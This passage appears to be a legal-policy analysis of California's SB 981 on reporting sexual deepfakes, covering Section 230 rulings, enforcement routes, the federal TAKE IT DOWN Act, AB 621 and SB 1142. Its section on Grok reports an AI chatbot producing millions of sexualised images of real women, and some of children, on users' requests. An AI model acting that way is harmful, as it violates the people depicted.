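The duty to provide a reporting mechanism is more likely to survive a legal challenge. The first condition in *Barnes* holds, but the second probably does not, because a platform can offer a reporting form, confirm receipt within 48 hours and send an update a week later without changing or removing any posts. A platform that breaks these duties has mishandled the person's complaint, regardless of what it publishes.

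The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument on 1 August 2025 in *Doe v. Twitter*. The plaintiffs were two boys whom a stranger had coerced into making sexual videos when they were 13. The videos later appeared on Twitter. When one of the boys reported them, the company at first found no violation and removed them only after a federal agent intervened.

The court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim that Twitter had designed its reporting tools so badly that users struggled to report child sexual abuse material. It also allowed a claim that the company had been too slow to alert the national clearinghouse for such material once it knew about the videos. It rejected claims that would have made Twitter liable for hosting or spreading them.

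That split matches the two halves of SB 981 well, but *Doe* did not involve a similar law. The boys' claim concerned a defective product and images of children, and the court decided only that the claim could go forward. Still, the decision is binding precedent in California's federal courts, and it supports the view that a state may require platforms to offer a usable way to complain.

If the reporting duty remained in force without the removal duty, victims could still report a deepfake and receive an acknowledgement, but they would lose the right to have it hidden. The platform would have to act only if its own policies or another law required it.

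### What happened to the platform law in *Kohls*

Four days after *Doe*, Judge Mendez ruled on AB 2655, the election law that most resembles SB 981. AB 2655 required large platforms to take user reports of election deepfakes and remove the worst of them close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez found that Section 230 overrode the entire law. "No parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged," he said from the bench, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

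The written judgment from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California followed on 20 August. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, a video platform. It is based only on Section 230 and does not decide the platforms' free speech claims.

The ruling on AB 2655 is the most direct evidence of how a court might treat SB 981, and it weighs against the duty to remove. It is also in some tension with *Doe*, because the court struck down AB 2655's reporting mechanism along with the rest of the law. One way to reconcile the two is that AB 2655's mechanism existed to trigger removals, while the claim in *Doe* concerned reporting tools on their own. SB 981's mechanism also leads to removal, and the law has no clause preserving the rest if a court strikes down one part. A judge who struck down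 the duty to remove would therefore have to decide whether the Legislature would have wanted a reporting form without a duty to act on it.

The judgment does not bind other courts and may be overturned on appeal. California appealed on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers answered on 11 March, defending the Section 230 ruling and arguing in the alternative that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment by interfering with platforms' moderation of political content. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April that briefing was still under way, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal since. A broad ruling on Section 230, for either side, would directly affect SB 981.

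### Has anyone challenged SB 981?

The legislative record contains no sign of a lawsuit against SB 981 itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2026 analysis listed the reporting duty as existing law and cited *Kohls* to show how courts treat deepfake laws. A ruling against SB 981, had one existed, would have been a more obvious choice. A case may still have been awaiting a decision at the time, or a platform may have filed one since.

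A platform that wants to test the law has a reason to sue first, as X did over AB 2655, rather than wait to be sued. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 immunity. If a victim sued a platform under SB 981 in federal court, the platform might therefore have to go through a full trial before it could ask the appeals court whether the duty to remove is valid. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) criticised the decision for exposing services to long and costly litigation.

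## Enforcement since 2025 and the federal 48-hour rule

SB 981 sets no fine and gives victims no right to sue, so anyone suing a platform needs to rely on another statute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected this to be the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice".

A business that breaks another law commits an "unlawful" practice, even if that law gives no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to bring an unlawful-practice claim based on a federal banking law, although Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law directly. A platform that offers no reporting mechanism, or ignores reports, could face a similar claim.

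### What the Unfair Competition Law offers

The Attorney General, district attorneys, and some city attorneys and county counsel can bring these cases. They don't have to show that anyone lost money.

Under Proposition 64, a 2004 ballot measure, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the violation. Humiliation and fear do not count, however severe. If the woman in Sacramento loses her job on the day the fake nude appears, her lost income does not qualify, because the platform had not yet broken any duty to her. She has a better argument if the platform ignores her report and she then pays a takedown service to get the picture removed.

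An organisation might find it easier to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state supreme court held that an organisation can meet the money-or-property test if it diverts staff time to counter an unlawful practice that threatens its mission. A victims' charity whose staff spend time following up ignored reports might qualify, as long as that work was not merely preparation for a lawsuit.

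Even a plaintiff who wins gets little. The Assembly committee noted that private plaintiffs can obtain only an injunction and restitution, so they cannot recover damages for distress. An injunction could order the platform to fix its reporting form or meet its deadlines, subject to Section 230. Restitution returns what the defendant took from the plaintiff, but most victims have paid the platform nothing.

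Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each ignored report as one violation, a platform that ignored 400 reports would pay at most $1 million. A company that intentionally disobeys an injunction won by a prosecutor risks an additional penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation.

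In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu used the Unfair Competition Law, along with state and federal pornography laws, to sue some of the largest websites that generate sexual deepfakes. But he later told legislators that the penalties available under prosecutors' general powers were "relatively small" and did little to deter, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025). Such penalties would deter the large social media companies covered by SB 981 even less, because they have much more money than most nudification sites.

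### How platforms handle reports

SB 981 does not require platforms to publish how many reports they receive or how they decide them. The public therefore has no official figures for judging compliance, and the best evidence about reporting systems comes from people who test them.

Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such a test on X before the law took effect and described it in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of women who do not exist. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and the other 25 under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

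The obvious explanation is that a platform can lose its protection from liability for infringement if it ignores a valid copyright notice, whereas in 2024 it usually faced no penalty for ignoring a report of a sexual deepfake. The gap of 25 to none is too large to be chance, but the audit cannot prove that the law caused it, because the two kinds of report also used different forms and procedures. The audit was also small, covered one platform and involved no real victims.

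If real Californians with accounts had made the same 25 nudity reports in 2025, leaving the pictures up for three weeks would have breached the duty to block them temporarily, but not the 30-day deadline for a decision.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, according to a newspaper analysis that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in 2026. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

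The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok created about three million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. Its broad definition included images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. SB 981 covers only images that show nudity or a sexual act, and neither estimate shows how many of the images did.

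The Center also found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses even after the posts were gone. These findings do not measure compliance with SB 981, because nobody knows whether the people depicted had reported the images. But if X responded to an SB 981 report by removing only the post, the image would arguably still be in public view.

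California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January 2026 and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later to xAI, the company that developed Grok. Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating and publishing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, stop helping others to do so, and stop producing sexual images of children. The company had five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists the laws that xAI had allegedly broken:

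- section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, the deepfake statute that AB 621 had just strengthened;
- section 647(j)(4) of the Penal Code, which includes the crime that SB 926 created;
- section 311 and the following sections of the Penal Code, on sexual images of children;
- section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which is the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 981 is not on the list, although section 17200 is the route by which a prosecutor would enforce it.

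The omission is understandable, because Bonta wanted xAI to stop making the pictures, and SB 981 only regulates how a platform handles reports about pictures already posted. If Grok posted a fake nude of a Californian with an X account, she could report it and X would have to hide it, but Grok could then make another without breaching SB 981. To prove a breach, the state would need evidence that X had mishandled users' reports, whereas Bonta's announcement relied on news coverage of what Grok was producing.

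Many of the pictures were also outside SB 981's scope. The law probably does not cover bikini images, and it does not cover a nude that someone generates in the separate Grok app and never posts on a social media platform. But it did cover a fake nude on X, whether a user or Grok had made it. Bonta could have asked X how many Californians had reported such images and what had happened to their reports. The announcement mentions no such request and addresses its demands to xAI as the maker, not to X as the host.

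In February, Bonta was still trying to confirm that the conduct had stopped. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that talks with xAI were continuing, that Bonta accused the company of deflecting responsibility, and that the company still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexualised content. xAI had announced in January that it was blocking edits that put real people in bikinis. Bonta believed that stopping would not excuse the company's past conduct.

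Virginia and Oregon went to court before California, suing X, its parent company SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) on 23 November 2026. Barmann (2026) reported no recent news of California's investigation in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*.

Both states rely on consumer protection laws, much as California would rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). It seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, the same amount as California's maximum. Section 230 is less likely to bar a claim about a company's own false statements than a claim that it failed to remove a post, so these cases may be little guide to whether SB 981's duty to remove is enforceable. The company responded that it had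 acted promptly to tighten its protections and that people who try to make such images should be prosecuted.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

While the Grok images were spreading, a group of state attorneys general urged xAI to honour removal requests. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) said federal law would require this from May, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act became enforceable. SB 981 already required X to handle Californian account holders' reports of sexual deepfakes.

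Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. Its criminal ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

| | SB 981 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The person depicted, if they are a California resident with an account | The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them |
| Real images | Probably not covered | Covered |
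| Consent that matters | To the use of the person's likeness in the material | To publication |
| During the review | Temporary block | No separate duty to hide the image |
| Deadline | 30 days from the confirmation, or at most 60 from the report | 48 hours from a valid request |
| Identical copies | No duty | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Safeguards against false requests | None specified | Signature and a statement of good-faith belief |
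| Updates to the person who asked | Confirmation, one written update and notice of any delay | None required |
| Enforcer | Public prosecutors, or a person who lost money or property, under the Unfair Competition Law | Federal Trade Commission |
| Platforms had to comply from | 1 January 2025 | 19 May 2026 |

The federal law is now better for most victims. Suppose the woman in Sacramento sends a valid federal request and an SB 981 report at noon on 1 March. Federal law requires the platform to remove the picture by noon on 3 March, while SB 981 requires it only to confirm by then that it has received her report.

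The federal law also helps people whom SB 981 leaves out. Victims don't need an account and can authorise a lawyer or friend to make the request. A woman who agreed to a private AI nude but not to its publication has a clear claim if she finds it online. The federal definition of an intimate image also includes sexual fluids on a person's body, which SB 981 omits.

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can treat a failure to comply as a breach of one of its own rules. If a company knowingly breaks those rules, the Commission can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, about 20 times California's maximum. But victims cannot sue under the removal provisions or make the Commission act.

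The federal law carries a greater risk of wrongful removal than SB 981 in one respect, because a platform has two days to decide a disputed case and is protected from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. The required signature and statement may discourage careless requests, but the Act has no counter-notice like the one in copyright law and no specific penalty for a false request. SB 981 gives reviewers more time, though the picture is supposed to stay hidden during the review.

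### What SB 981 still does

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly displace state removal laws. A platform would also struggle to argue that the act conflicts with SB 981, because it can comply with both by removing a deepfake within 48 hours and sending the messages that SB 981 requires. Section 230 remains the more serious threat to SB 981. It is much less of a threat to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because that act is a later federal statute that specifically requires removal.

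The temporary block is SB 981's most useful addition to the federal rule. The federal 48 hours start only when the victim submits a valid request, which must include a signature, a good-faith statement, contact details and enough information to find the image. SB 981 has no such formalities, so a report through the platform's mechanism is enough to trigger the block. The block can also help during the 48 hours if the platform starts it promptly.

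The status messages are a smaller benefit. They give the victim written evidence of when the platform received her report, which she could pass to a prosecutor or to the Federal Trade Commission. SB 981 also lets California prosecutors bring their own case if the Commission has other priorities.

### AB 621 and the businesses behind deepfake sites

California's next major law on the subject, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), targeted the people who make sexual deepfakes and the companies that help them, and did not change the reporting procedure. It rewrote section 1708.86 of the Civil Code. Its changes include a new claim against anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation and disclosure of a sexual deepfake, or its disclosure by someone else.

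The law mainly targets "deepfake pornography services", meaning websites, apps and other services whose primary purpose is to create such material. It presumes that their operators knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the operators can produce that person's express written consent. A disclaimer forbidding users to make nonconsensual images is not a defence.

The law also covers companies that supply these services, such as web hosts and payment companies. A victim or prosecutor can send a supplier evidence that it is keeping an unlawful deepfake service running. If the supplier does not take all necessary steps to stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is liable too. A court can extend this period for a police investigation.

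AB 621 also made it easier to sue individuals. Someone who reposts a deepfake made by another person can now be liable if they reasonably should have known that the person depicted had not consented to its creation, even if they did not actually know.

The remedies are much stronger than those for violating SB 981. A victim who suffers harm can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, and can recover legal fees. A public prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone suffered harm. These penalties are 10 and 20 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

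Sam Dordulian, a former sex crimes prosecutor who now represents victims, told CalMatters that X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621. The case is more complicated than one against a nudification app because Grok's primary purpose is not to make sexual deepfakes, so the presumption about consent would probably not apply. The state would have to prove that the company knew or should have known that the women had not consented, or that it knowingly or recklessly helped users. The state would also need images that meet the law's definition of nudity or sexual conduct, which an ordinary bikini picture does not meet.

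SB 981 lacks penalties, and AB 621 does not add them. AB 621 exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, even where a platform might seem to aid the disclosure of a user's deepfake by ignoring a report about it. AB 621 also does not cover someone who makes a deepfake without sharing it. Dordulian described a client, a nanny, who allegedly found sexual deepfakes of herself on her employer's iPad. Without evidence that he had shared them, she had to rely on general claims such as negligence and emotional distress.

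### The failure of SB 1142

Senator Becker's SB 1142 came closest to fixing SB 981's reporting procedure, but by the time it stalled, it no longer required platforms to remove much. The last text, dated 23 April and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1142* (2026), dropped the 48-hour review of users' reports. It would have covered only platforms with more than two million monthly users that included a generative AI tool for making replicas of other people. These platforms would have had to give people, including those without accounts, a "clear, conspicuous, and easy-to-use" way to report unlawful replicas. A platform could have used its TAKE IT DOWN Act process for this if that process accepted reports of any breach of the platform's terms or the law.

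The 48-hour duty to remove would have applied only after a victim submitted a certified court order or judgment, and an ordinary report would not have triggered a deadline. The platform would also have had to look for known identical copies. Requiring a court ruling first would have answered much of the free speech objection, but it would also have sent victims back to the slow and expensive litigation that SB 981 was meant to spare them.

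The bill kept its daily penalties, which the Attorney General or a city attorney could have sought. On 11 May the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to place it on the suspense file, which holds bills with significant costs for a later decision. Three days later the committee kept the bill there, according to LegiScan. The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so reviving the proposal will require a new bill.
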